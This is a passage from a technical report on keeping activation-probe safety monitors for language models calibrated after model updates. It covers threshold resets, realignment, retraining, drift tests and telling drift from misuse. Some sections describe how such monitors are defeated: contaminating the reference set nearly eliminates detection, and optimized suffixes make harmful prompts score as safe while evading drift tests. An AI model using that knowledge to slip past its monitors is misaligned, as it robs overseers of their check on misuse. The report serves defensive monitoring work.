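4. Calculate the false-positive rate separately for the main tasks, languages and prompt lengths, and for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
5. Run labeled harmful prompts from every category that the monitor has to cover, and compare its decision on each prompt before and after the update. Comparing the same prompts makes a small set more informative. If ten out of 100 change from caught to missed and none change the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 500 times. Keep these prompts secret from whoever supplies the update.
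6. Calculate AUROC, and plot each prompt's new score against its old one. In the worked example, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of 0.5, so the ranking is intact and only the threshold is wrong. A wide scatter with less separation between harmful and harmless prompts suggests a weaker signal. In Varshney's artificial tests, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

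## Repairing a baseline after an update

When checks after an update show that the alarm rate has changed, an engineer can often restore it by recomputing only the threshold. Other repairs recompute more of the monitor, up to training a new probe. Shire and Kim tried several repairs on their nine Phase 1 cases. The table gives the average false-positive rate after each repair, for a target of 1%.

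| Repair | Recomputed | From | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reset | Threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98% to 1.02% |
| Threshold reset | Threshold | 1,000 new harmless prompts | 0.96% to 1.02% |
| Quantile transfer | Threshold | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98% to 1.09% |
| Quantile transfer | Threshold | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12% to 0.31% |
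| Restandardization | Mean and spread of every coordinate | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01% to 1.71% |
| Restandardization | Mean and spread of every coordinate | Live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7% to 24.4% |

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, an engineer runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe and sets the threshold so that 1% of the new scores reach it. In the earlier example, where an update turned every score *s* into 0.5 + 1.2*s*, the threshold would move from 2.326 to 3.291. This would restore the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate, because that update only shifted and stretched the scores.

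Resetting the baseline after a real update may not return detection to its old level. The Mistral probe caught 39.6% of harmful Aegis prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven cases, it ended close to its old level or above it. A reset can't improve on these results because it doesn't change how the probe ranks prompts.

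Resetting the threshold also does little when an update affects only some harmless prompts. After the Phi-3.5 update, false alarms increased on safe prompts that sound dangerous, but the overall false-alarm rate barely rose. A reset would have moved the threshold only slightly and left most of the extra false alarms in place.

The stored prompts have to come from the population where the alarm rate is supposed to hold. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous conference submission in which the rate stayed off target when the reference prompts came from a different population.

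The averages in the table hide the error of any single reset, which with 1,000 prompts may well leave the rate at 0.7% or 1.3%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which concerns adversarial inputs to classifiers, gives a rule that keeps the average from exceeding the target α. The engineer sorts *n* harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, flagging only scores above it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, *k* is 991, which is the tenth-highest score. The rule works with as few as 99 prompts, far fewer than the 299 that Gao's formula requires, because it controls only the average over many possible calibration sets. Gao's formula limits the risk that one particular threshold exceeds the target. Both assume that future harmless prompts resemble the stored ones.

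Another shortcut uses the two-moment model to move the threshold, as if the update had only shifted and stretched the harmless scores. When Shire and Kim tried this on a monitor that scores prompts by their similarity to stored examples, detection fell to 0–0.3% at most layers of Qwen2.5. On Mistral, the false-positive rate was 3 to 55 times the intended rate. A distance score is built similarly, so setting its threshold by counting scores is safer.

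### Calibrating every alarm rate at once

A service may use several thresholds on the same score, for example to log the top 10% of harmless prompts, send the top 1% to a second check and block the top 0.1%. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting the score to a scale on which each value always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. At each release, the engineer recomputes the conversion from scores on harmless prompts, so services can keep their thresholds.

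The conversion starts by sorting the *n* harmless scores. The *k*-th highest gets the estimated false-positive rate

p = (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365)

The simple estimate, *k*/*n*, is slightly too high because the threshold is one of the scores being counted. For the tenth of 1,000 scores, the formula gives 0.968% instead of 1%. Linear interpolation between these points gives a false-positive rate for every possible score. A fixed logarithmic scale then converts the rates into calibrated scores: 10% becomes 0.1, 1% becomes 0.3, 0.1% becomes 0.5 and 0.01% becomes 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 therefore flags about 0.32% of harmless inputs, whichever version of the detector produced the score.

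Low rates take a lot of data. To estimate a rate *p* to within a relative error *r*, Berlin recommends about 4/(r²p) harmless examples:

| Target false-positive rate | Examples for ±50% | Examples for ±25% | Examples for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

The only test used credit-card transactions. Berlin fitted the conversion on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. At targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the measured rates were 10.053%, 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The accuracy at 0.1% was partly luck, because only about 60 of the fitting transactions lay above that threshold and a relative error of 13% would have been normal.

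The test also involved only one version of the detector, so it shows that the conversion works on new transactions, but not that it stays accurate across releases. In principle it should, because the engineer recomputes the conversion for each release, as with a threshold reset. It also shares the limits of a reset, since a detector that no longer caught any fraud would still get a perfectly calibrated scale.

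### Carrying a rank over on live traffic

An engineer without stored harmless prompts can use unlabeled traffic instead. In quantile transfer, the engineer scores recent prompts with the monitor from before the update and the one from after it, finds the old threshold's rank among the old scores, and sets the new threshold at the same rank among the new scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. If the old threshold flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 40% of the harmful ones, it raises about 14 alarms, so the new threshold would be the 14th-highest new score.

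This works as long as the share of harmful prompts stays the same. If it rises, harmful prompts take up more of the top ranks and push the threshold up, so the monitor catches a smaller share of them. In the example with harmless scores centered on 0 and harmful scores on 3, a threshold of 2.326 flags about 1.74% of traffic that is 1% harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the engineer still flags 1.74%, the threshold rises to about 3.4 and detection falls from 75% to 34%, even though the model hasn't changed. Shire and Kim measured the same effect after real updates. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the monitors caught 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, and when it rose to 25%, they caught no more than 7%.

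The remedy is to score the same prompts with the old and updated models, because the share of harmful prompts can't change between the two runs. The service has to keep the text of some recent traffic to do this, which its privacy rules may not allow. If they do allow it, the service would usually do better to have people check 1,000 of those prompts and reset the threshold using the harmless ones.

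Statistical corrections for a changed share of harmful prompts do not remove the need for new labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) applied a probe on a video-language model to a new benchmark, which is an input shift rather than an update. Accuracy was 0.138 at the old threshold and 0.868 at one chosen with labels from the new benchmark. A standard correction for a changed share of positives could not replace those labels, because it starts from the share of inputs flagged at the old threshold, and that share was already wrong.

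### Re-estimating feature means and spreads

Before applying their weights, many probes standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. An update that shifts or stretches the coordinates makes the stored means and standard deviations wrong. Restandardization replaces them with values from the new model and keeps the weights and the threshold.

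Whether restandardization works depends on the prompts used. Restandardizing on the probe's original training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, brought the false-positive rate close to its target. Updating the means alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, although this estimate is imprecise (64% to 91%). Restandardizing on live traffic, which is almost all harmless, gave worse results than no repair in eight of nine cases.

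A probe with a single coordinate shows why. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the balanced training set, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a threshold of 2.326 becomes 0.46 after standardization. If the engineer then re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from harmless prompts alone, they become 0 and 1. The threshold is still 0.46, so the probe now flags 32% of harmless prompts.

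Restandardization therefore requires stored harmful and harmless prompts in their original proportion. It needs no new labels, but an engineer with these prompts could also reset the threshold or retrain the probe. Its main advantage over a threshold reset is that it can correct coordinates that have shifted or stretched by different amounts, which may also improve the probe's ranking of prompts.

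### Mapping the new activations back

Realignment converts each new activation into an estimate of what the old model would have produced, and then applies the old probe. To fit the conversion, an engineer runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models. Each prompt gives a pair, the old activation *h* and the new activation *h′*. A ridge map chooses the matrix *A* that minimizes

Σ ‖A(h′ − m′) − (h − m)‖² + λ‖A‖²

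where *m* and *m′* are the average old and new activations. The term with λ keeps the entries of *A* small, which is necessary when there are fewer prompts than coordinates. An orthogonal Procrustes map minimizes the same sum without that term, but *A* may only rotate or reflect the activations, so it can't change the distances between them.

For a model with 4,096 coordinates, *A* has 16.8 million entries, but a linear probe uses only a small part of that information. Applying a ridge map and then the old probe gives exactly the same scores as using ridge regression to fit new weights that predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. The engineer can store the combined weights and discard the map, so realignment takes little compute to run.

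A map fitted only on harmless prompts captures how harmless activations moved. It will convert harmful activations correctly only if they moved in the same way, which is doubtful after training that changes how the model responds to harmful requests. In Tsatsos's controls, distillation rotated other directions about as much as the safety direction. This is mildly encouraging because it means the movement was not specific to harmful content.

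Duan tested realignment as the easiest of four possible repairs. The others, in order of increasing effort, were recalibrating the scores, fitting a small classifier on a few labels and fully retraining the probe. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and realignment was enough for the other 111.

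The criterion is lenient, since going from 0.69 to 0.71 would pass, but the recoveries were much better. Privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes much worse, so the gain came from correctly pairing old and new activations.

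Shire and Kim reached a much less favorable result. They fitted both kinds of map on 1,000 stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. The two studies can both be right because they measured different things:

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Enough of the lost AUROC returns | False-positive rate at the old threshold is within a factor of 1.5 of its target |
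| Probes before repair | 111 had lost AUROC | None had lost enough AUROC to count as stale |
| Result | All 111 repaired | Ridge map missed the target in 27 of 27 cases, Procrustes map in 13 of 27 |

A small error in the mapped scores is enough to produce both results at once. Suppose a ridge map restores the old ranking perfectly but shrinks every score to 80% of its former value, as regression on limited data tends to do. In the running example, AUROC stays at 0.983. At the old threshold, though, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18% and detection from 75% to 54%. (Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation, since an earlier prediction by Shire and Kim about how each map would change the spread of the scores failed.)

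With the Procrustes map, the remaining error was mostly a shift and stretch of the scores, and the two-moment model matched the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in all 81 tests. A threshold reset corrects this kind of error, so an engineer should realign first and then reset the threshold on harmless prompts not used to fit the map. Nobody has reported this combination on probes like Duan's, but the reset should restore the false-positive rate however the map changed the scores.

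Realignment is worth trying only when the ranking has worsened. In Shire and Kim's cases there was almost nothing to gain from it, and resetting the threshold alone fixed what the maps did not. Even when the ranking has worsened, realignment may not work. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission that followed probes through the post-training of Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe in that study, but it sometimes fell short of the retrained probe or did worse than the unrepaired one.

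### Training the probe again

Retraining fits new probe weights to the new model's activations for labeled prompts. It is the only repair here that can benefit when an update makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate. In Duan's experiment, retraining recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. In Shire and Kim's cases, where little had been lost, a retrained probe's AUROC was typically only 0.002 higher than the old probe's on the original model.

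The amount of work depends on what the labels describe. A request for malware remains harmful whichever model receives it, so an engineer who kept the labeled training prompts can reuse them. If the probe predicts something about the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse or answer correctly, the old labels may be wrong for the new model. Someone then has to collect the new model's answers and label them.

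A retrained probe also needs a new threshold, because its scores are on a different scale. The results of Tehabsim and colleagues suggest that the engineer should set it using prompts from live traffic or a similar source, not examples left over from the training data. The new probe may also rely on different cues in the text than the old one did, so it has to pass the original tests on unfamiliar tasks, languages and prompt lengths again.

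### Refitting a distance score

A distance score has no trained weights to preserve, so an engineer can compute a new baseline by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model. The engineer then recomputes the mean and covariance or, for a nearest-neighbor score, stores the new activations. Realignment is unnecessary because it estimates a large map to reuse an old mean that is easy to replace. The proportion of harmful prompts, which complicates restandardization, is not a problem here because the baseline is meant to describe only harmless prompts.

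The engineer also has to reset the threshold, using different prompts from those used to estimate the mean and covariance, as with the original baseline. *A Few Large Shifts* splits harmless data into three parts: one to fit the parts of the score, one to put them on a common scale and one to set the threshold. An engineer who refits the scale after a change of model or population needs a separate sample from the new setting to set the threshold. With only 1,000 stored prompts, the engineer may have to accept a rough estimate of either the covariance or the threshold.

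If the updated model misbehaves on the reference prompts, refitting the baseline will build that misbehavior into the definition of normal, as with the backdoored models that misbehaved on clean prompts. Resetting only the threshold carries less of this risk because it keeps the old direction or mean. Before refitting, an engineer should compare the old and new models' answers to the reference prompts and find out why any changed.

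### Probes built on angles to fixed examples

All these repairs begin after a probe has stopped working. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe a probe that is less likely to need them. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and represent each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

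R(x) = [∠(g(x), g(a₁)), …, ∠(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here *g(x)* joins the activations from many layers into one vector, *a₁* to *aₖ* are the anchors, and the angle between two vectors is the arccosine of their cosine similarity. With 300 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and a linear probe learns from these lists. The list has the same length for every model, so layers and activation sizes don't need to match.

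Bakker and Louizos also tested anchored probes in the Qwen2.5 experiments where ordinary XSTest probes went stale. The table shows the change in AUROC after each update. The ordinary and single-layer results are averages over six layers, and the six-layer version combines those same layers. For one column, they reran the anchors through the updated model.

| Model | Update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers | Anchored, six layers, anchors rerun | Anchored, single layer |
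|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.003 | | −0.026 |
| 3B | LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.032 | −0.068 |
| 3B | LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.065 | −0.040 |
| 3B | QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.034 | −0.074 |
| 3B | QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.058 | −0.071 |
| 7B | 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | +0.001 | | −0.004 |
| 7B | LoRA, 256 examples | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.130 |
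| 7B | LoRA, 512 examples | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.065 |
| 7B | QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.067 |
| 7B | QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.015 | −0.075 |

The six-layer anchored probe lost much less performance than the ordinary one after every fine-tune. Much of this stability may come from combining layers, since single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes on the fine-tuned 7B model. An ordinary probe on all six layers would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The results don't clearly support a geometric explanation, in which an update rotates all activations together and so preserves the angles between them. That explanation requires the anchors to rotate too, but rerunning them through the updated model gave no consistent benefit and often did harm.

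Anchored probes can also work on a different model after one unlabeled run of the anchors through it. Ordinary probes can't, even if the sizes match. When Bakker and Louizos swapped ordinary quiz-question probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes performed at chance. The next table shows AUROC for anchored probes. The researchers chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels. The last three columns show models from outside the original pools.

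| Property | Probe from the same model | Transferred within the pool | To Olmo 3 7B | To Gemma 3 12B | To GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in quiz questions | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Correct math solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | | | 0.524 |

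Transfer worked well for quiz questions and unreliably for safety. The BeaverTails figures for the three outside models are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe. The math result on GPT-OSS is a clear failure, since a probe trained on that model reached 0.787, which shows that the information was present and the transferred probe failed to detect it. Losses were also larger at a fixed false-positive rate than in AUROC. On math problems, at a 10% false-positive rate, a probe from the same model identified 49.1% of correct solutions, while a transferred probe identified 38.7%.

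An engineer can't tell which case applies without labeled examples from the new model. For harmful prompts, the engineer can use stored labels both to test the transferred probe and to train a new one, so transfer saves little. Transfer is more useful when the labels depend on the model's answers, because a small, newly labeled test set may be enough to confirm that the old probe works. The update experiments measured only AUROC, so an anchored probe needs its alarm rate checked like any other probe, and probably needs its threshold reset.

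### Protecting the reference set

A few wrong entries in the reference set can disable a repaired monitor. In Shire and Kim's tests, resetting the threshold with 1% of the set contaminated almost eliminated detection. In four of the nine cases, 0.5% contamination lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points. Realignment was much less sensitive to contamination, but resetting the threshold afterwards brings the weakness back. Here too, the drop in false alarms can look like an improvement.

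The reference set therefore needs tighter access control than ordinary test data. Only a few named people should be able to change it, and neither the supplier of the update nor an automatic feed of live traffic should have write access. Each prompt should have a record of its origin, when it was added and who approved it. A cryptographic hash of the file reveals any later change. Shire and Kim hash the input files in their own study and treat a run as invalid if it has no record of those hashes. A hash can't reveal an entry that was wrong from the start, so the record of origin matters too.

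An engineer can test a reset threshold directly with a second set of harmless prompts, collected and stored separately from the first. The engineer resets the threshold using one set and counts how many prompts in the other reach it. With 1,000 prompts in each set and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the count should be around ten. If both sets are sound, a count of zero will occur only about once in a thousand resets, so a zero is reason enough to keep the new threshold out of use until someone has inspected the set used to compute it. The engineer can then run labeled harmful prompts, also stored separately, to check whether the monitor still detects them.

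## Deciding when to recalibrate

An engineer can check whether the baseline is out of date after every change to the model or its template, after a statistical test on live traffic raises an alarm, or on fixed dates. None of these checks should lead to recalibration automatically. Every reset threshold has some sampling error, so resetting one that is still correct only replaces one random error with another. If nothing has changed, it is better to add the new harmless scores to the old ones, which makes the estimate more precise.

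### After every change to the model or template

Only checking after a known change can find a problem before it affects live traffic. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning by default, and making quick spot checks after quantization, which harmed his probes in rare cases. Changes to files other than the weights should also trigger a check. In seven of the 18 model pairs that Shire and Kim numbered, the configuration file changed too, including settings such as how the model encodes positions or the maximum prompt length. Someone who hosts the model can store a cryptographic hash of every file that affects the activations, including the chat template and the default system prompt, and compare the hashes whenever the service restarts.

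That doesn't work when somebody else hosts the model and changes it without saying so. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes from outside. The tester sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester compares averages over two sets of requests, then shuffles the requests between the sets to estimate how often chance would produce an equally large difference. On five open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the model's text.

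Chauvin and colleagues ran hourly checks for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a model served by one of ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. The annual rate per endpoint ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. The 19 OpenAI endpoints were observed for a total of 6.9 endpoint-years, so their true rate could be as high as about 0.4 a year. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

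The average could be wrong in either direction. Chauvin and colleagues counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they will have missed small updates. They also could not tell a new model from new hardware, so some of the shifts they counted may not have required recalibration. The GPU change that Shire and Kim tested barely affected the false-positive rate. An API normally returns text and sometimes log-probabilities but not activations, so the provider has to run any activation monitor on a hosted model. The provider's monitoring team could still use this method to learn of changes that another team forgot to announce.

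### A control limit on daily alarms

The simplest test on live traffic is to compare each day's number of alarms with its usual range. Factories have long set such limits at three standard deviations above and below the average. For a monitor that flags 1% of *n* harmless prompts a day, the average is 0.01*n* and the standard deviation is √(*n* × 0.01 × 0.99). The last two columns of the table show the chance that a single day's count reaches a limit after the false-positive rate has changed.

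| Harmless prompts a day | Usual alarms | Alarm counts outside the limits | Rate doubles to 2% | Rate halves to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0, or 20 and above | 53% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 70 and below, or 130 and above | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With 10,000 prompts a day, the engineer will almost certainly notice a doubled alarm rate within a day. With 1,000, the count crosses the limit on only about half of days, which is tolerable because the average delay is about two days. A halved rate is much harder to detect at this volume, because only a day with no alarms would count as abnormal, and the engineer would wait about 150 days for one. When nothing has changed, the count crosses a limit about once a year at either volume.

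These figures assume that alarms are independent. In practice, one customer may send the same flagged prompt 40 times, and weekends may differ from weekdays. The engineer should therefore estimate the standard deviation from several weeks of real counts. If it is twice the theoretical value, the chance of noticing a doubled rate on a given day falls to about 92% with 10,000 prompts and 17% with 1,000.

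### Tests that accumulate evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects smaller changes by adding up the daily excess. The engineer takes each day's count, subtracts the usual average and divides by the usual standard deviation to get *z*, then updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

An alarm is raised when the total reaches 5. On normal days, subtracting 0.5 keeps the total near zero. If the average count rises by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches 5 after about ten days. With 1,000 prompts a day, such a rise means the false-positive rate has gone from 1% to about 1.3%. If the counts are normally distributed, the three-sigma limit would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise. A second running total for unusually low counts would detect the halved rate in five or six days instead of 150.

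With these settings, CUSUM is guaranteed to average about 930 days between false alarms, provided we know how the counts vary when nothing has changed. The upper three-sigma limit averages about 740 days. Real counts are slightly skewed, which makes false alarms more frequent with both methods.

A windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the most recent scores with a stored reference set. If the scores are normally distributed and the whole distribution moves up far enough to double a 1% false-positive rate, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is 0.11. That gap is significant at the usual 5% level with about 320 scores in each set. If the rate doubles because only the highest scores move, the gap is just 0.01, and each set would need about 37,000 scores.

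The 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. An engineer who ran the test daily on new data would get about 18 false alarms a year. To avoid this, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) simulates 50 streams of ordinary prompts, records the largest gap in each and sets the limit at the 97th percentile of those gaps. This limit controls false alarms only over streams of the same length, and only if live traffic resembles the simulated traffic.

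Betting-based tests can offer a guarantee that doesn't expire. The engineer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on every prompt that alarms have become more common, at odds that would be fair if the false-positive rate were still 1%:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ [1 + λ(xₜ − 0.01)]

Here *x* is 1 if the prompt raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, each alarm nearly doubles the money and each prompt without one reduces it by about 1%. The odds are fair, so the expected profit is zero while the rate stays at 1%. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α at that rate is at most α. An engineer who concludes that the rate has risen once the money reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of doing so when the rate hasn't changed, however long the test runs. If the rate doubles just as the test starts, the money typically reaches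 20 dollars after about 770 prompts.

A change that comes later is harder to detect because the test will have lost its stake. After 10,000 prompts at the old rate, the balance would typically be less than a trillionth of a dollar. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version that adds a new dollar with every observation:

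Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

where *r* is the return on the latest bet. The guarantee is now that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α. For no more than one false alarm a year at 1,000 prompts a day, the alarm level would have to be 365,000 dollars. A doubled false-positive rate would reach it within about three days on average.

Zhou and colleagues also let the bet adapt as data comes in, whereas a fixed test requires someone to guess in advance what will change. Their program trains a classifier to tell recent observations from earlier ones, then bets that the next observation will look recent. It sets fair odds using the average over a calibration set, so the guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large set, though 30 examples were enough in their simulations.

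### How the tests performed

Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method on the scores of four safety classifiers that read text. Each of the 800 streams started with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the streams, the test raised an alarm only after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the failures were all false alarms.

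These changes were unusually easy to detect, because the traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In simulations where only some of the prompts changed, 20% of traffic had to change before the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it at least 80% of the time. CUSUM needed only a 4% change, but took about 930 prompts to detect it. Misuse could rise a hundredfold, from one prompt in 10,000 to one in 100, and still be well below either level.

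False alarms are the larger practical problem. They occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a change, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with 1,000 prompts a day would have roughly 15 to 70 false alarms a year. When Leong added creative writing, code and multi-turn chats to the harmless traffic, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit again on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The effect of mixed traffic on CUSUM is unclear because two runs of the same experiment gave different results. Nearly every stream had a false alarm in one run, while the rate hardly changed in the other.

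Leong found no speed advantage for a betting-based test, so the reason to choose one is its guarantee. When both tests used the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and change, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting-based test.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar et al., 2026) tested drift detection on the hidden states of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models choose from a list of options in tasks such as identifying what a bank customer wants. The researchers averaged the final layer's activations over each input and measured the distance from that average to its nearest neighbors in a reference set. CUSUM on this distance caught 97% to 98% of complete switches to a new subject, after about 12 inputs. It caught at most 1% of cases in which the kinds of input stayed the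 same but some became much more common.

A test that counted the model's answers caught 95% to 99% of those cases, after about 36 inputs. A monitor could similarly count alarms by category, since the total can stay the same while one category grows and another shrinks. The answer-counting test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%. Several other detectors also exceeded the target, so the simulations used to set the alarm limits somewhat underestimated the false alarm rate.

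Zhou and colleagues used real records from a hospital system whose software drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. They took notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the supplier's model. All the adaptive tests detected the update faster than the fixed ones. One version, which bets on concepts proposed by a language model, also showed that doctors needed to restructure drafts or delete redundant text less often after the update. The data was text, but the same test could run on activations.

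### Telling drift from misuse

An alarm from any of these tests shows that something has changed, but not whether users have found a harmless new task or an attacker has arrived. The share of all prompts that a monitor flags is

A = (1 − π)F + πD

where π is the share of harmful prompts, *F* is the false-positive rate and *D* is the true-positive rate. Live traffic reveals only *A*, and many combinations of the other three numbers can produce the same value.

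Suppose a service with 10,000 prompts a day usually gets about 100 alarms a day but now gets 200. *F* may have risen from 1% to 2% because users started translating medical leaflets. Or *F* may still be 1% and *D* 40%, with someone now sending about 260 harmful prompts a day. The engineer should raise the threshold in the first case, but doing so in the second would hide the attack. Leong's experiment has the same ambiguity, because his changed prompts differed from the reference in both wording and harmfulness.

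A reviewer can tell these explanations apart by labeling a few alarms. Under the first, nearly every alarm is false, while under the second about half are real. If 20 randomly chosen alarms are all false, the second explanation is practically ruled out, because it would produce that result only about one time in a million. The engineer should also run the stored prompts through the current model. If their scores have changed, then the model or its template has changed, even if the release notes list no change. Otherwise, the traffic has changed.

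Misuse that the monitor scores as harmless may not trigger any test. Leong added harmful prompts to one classifier's traffic, with suffixes that an attacker had optimized to make that classifier score them as safe. The test on the classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

### Checking on fixed dates

Scheduled checks are slower than a drift test at finding the changes that the test can detect. With quarterly checks, a sudden change goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average. At 10,000 prompts a day, a false-positive rate that doubled from 1% to 2% would produce about 4,500 extra false alarms in that time. A control limit would catch the increase within a day.

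Fixed dates are more useful for changes that don't affect the number of alarms, such as a loss of detection in one category of misuse. They also help with gradual change. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, which reduces false alarms as harmless traffic changes, but a slow increase in misuse can also shift the reference and go undetected. Comparing recent scores with the original reference every few months would show how far the rolling one has moved.

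Rerunning stored prompts through an unchanged model only reproduces the old scores, so a scheduled check also needs new data. A sample of recent traffic shows whether the stored harmless prompts still resemble what users send, and recent examples of misuse show whether the monitor catches current attacks.

Saeed and colleagues tested a similar separation between checking and acting, but for retraining a model rather than recalibrating a monitor. Their system kept an update only if it clearly improved accuracy on 80 held-out examples. It rejected retraining in all six runs where the data had not changed. But on the larger model it also rejected a probably useful update in all three runs, because 80 examples were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. A recalibration rule can fail in the same way if its test set is too small.

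### How often recalibration falls due

The number of recalibrations a year depends mostly on how often the model changes. The estimate below compares a fixed version of a hosted model, an endpoint that always serves the latest version, and a model that a company hosts and fine-tunes monthly. The rate of silent changes is the average that Chauvin and colleagues measured. The other event counts are assumptions that an engineer should replace with figures from the provider's release history and the service's own logs.

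| Events a year | Fixed hosted version | Always-latest endpoint | Self-hosted, fine-tuned monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced model changes (assumed) | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Silent changes (measured average) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Template or system prompt changes (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmed changes in traffic (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks due | about 6 | about 11 | 16 |
| Recalibrations due | about 4 | about 6 | about 15 |

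The fixed version has one announced change, on the assumption that the provider retires it after a year and the service has to move to a new one. The last row is based on the assumption that a new threshold is needed after every monthly fine-tune, every confirmed change in traffic and half of the other events. We chose half because, in Shire and Kim's results, two of the four updates from one chat model to a newer one at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate. Four updates are too few to estimate the true share with any precision. Counting every fine-tune is cautious, and reflects the large errors Shire and Kim measured after only 25 training steps.

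If the always-latest endpoint got a new model every month instead of every two months, its total would rise from about 6 recalibrations to about 9. Assuming the highest rate of silent changes, 2.2 a year, would add less than one recalibration to either hosted case. In Duan's experiments, LoRA caused a large drop in AUROC in 43% of cases. At that rate, about five of the twelve monthly fine-tunes would need more than a new threshold.

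Quarterly checks would add little to these totals. If events arrive at random, a fixed version with six events a year will have about one quarter a year without an event, and the company that fine-tunes monthly will have no such quarters.

These estimates can't replace a long record of a real baseline. Chauvin and colleagues followed models for months but measured output probabilities rather than activations. The hospital data covers about four months but consists only of text. Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim studied activations, but they compared one version of a model with another instead of following a service over time. None of these studies shows how far an activation baseline drifts over months of production.

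### What each recalibration costs

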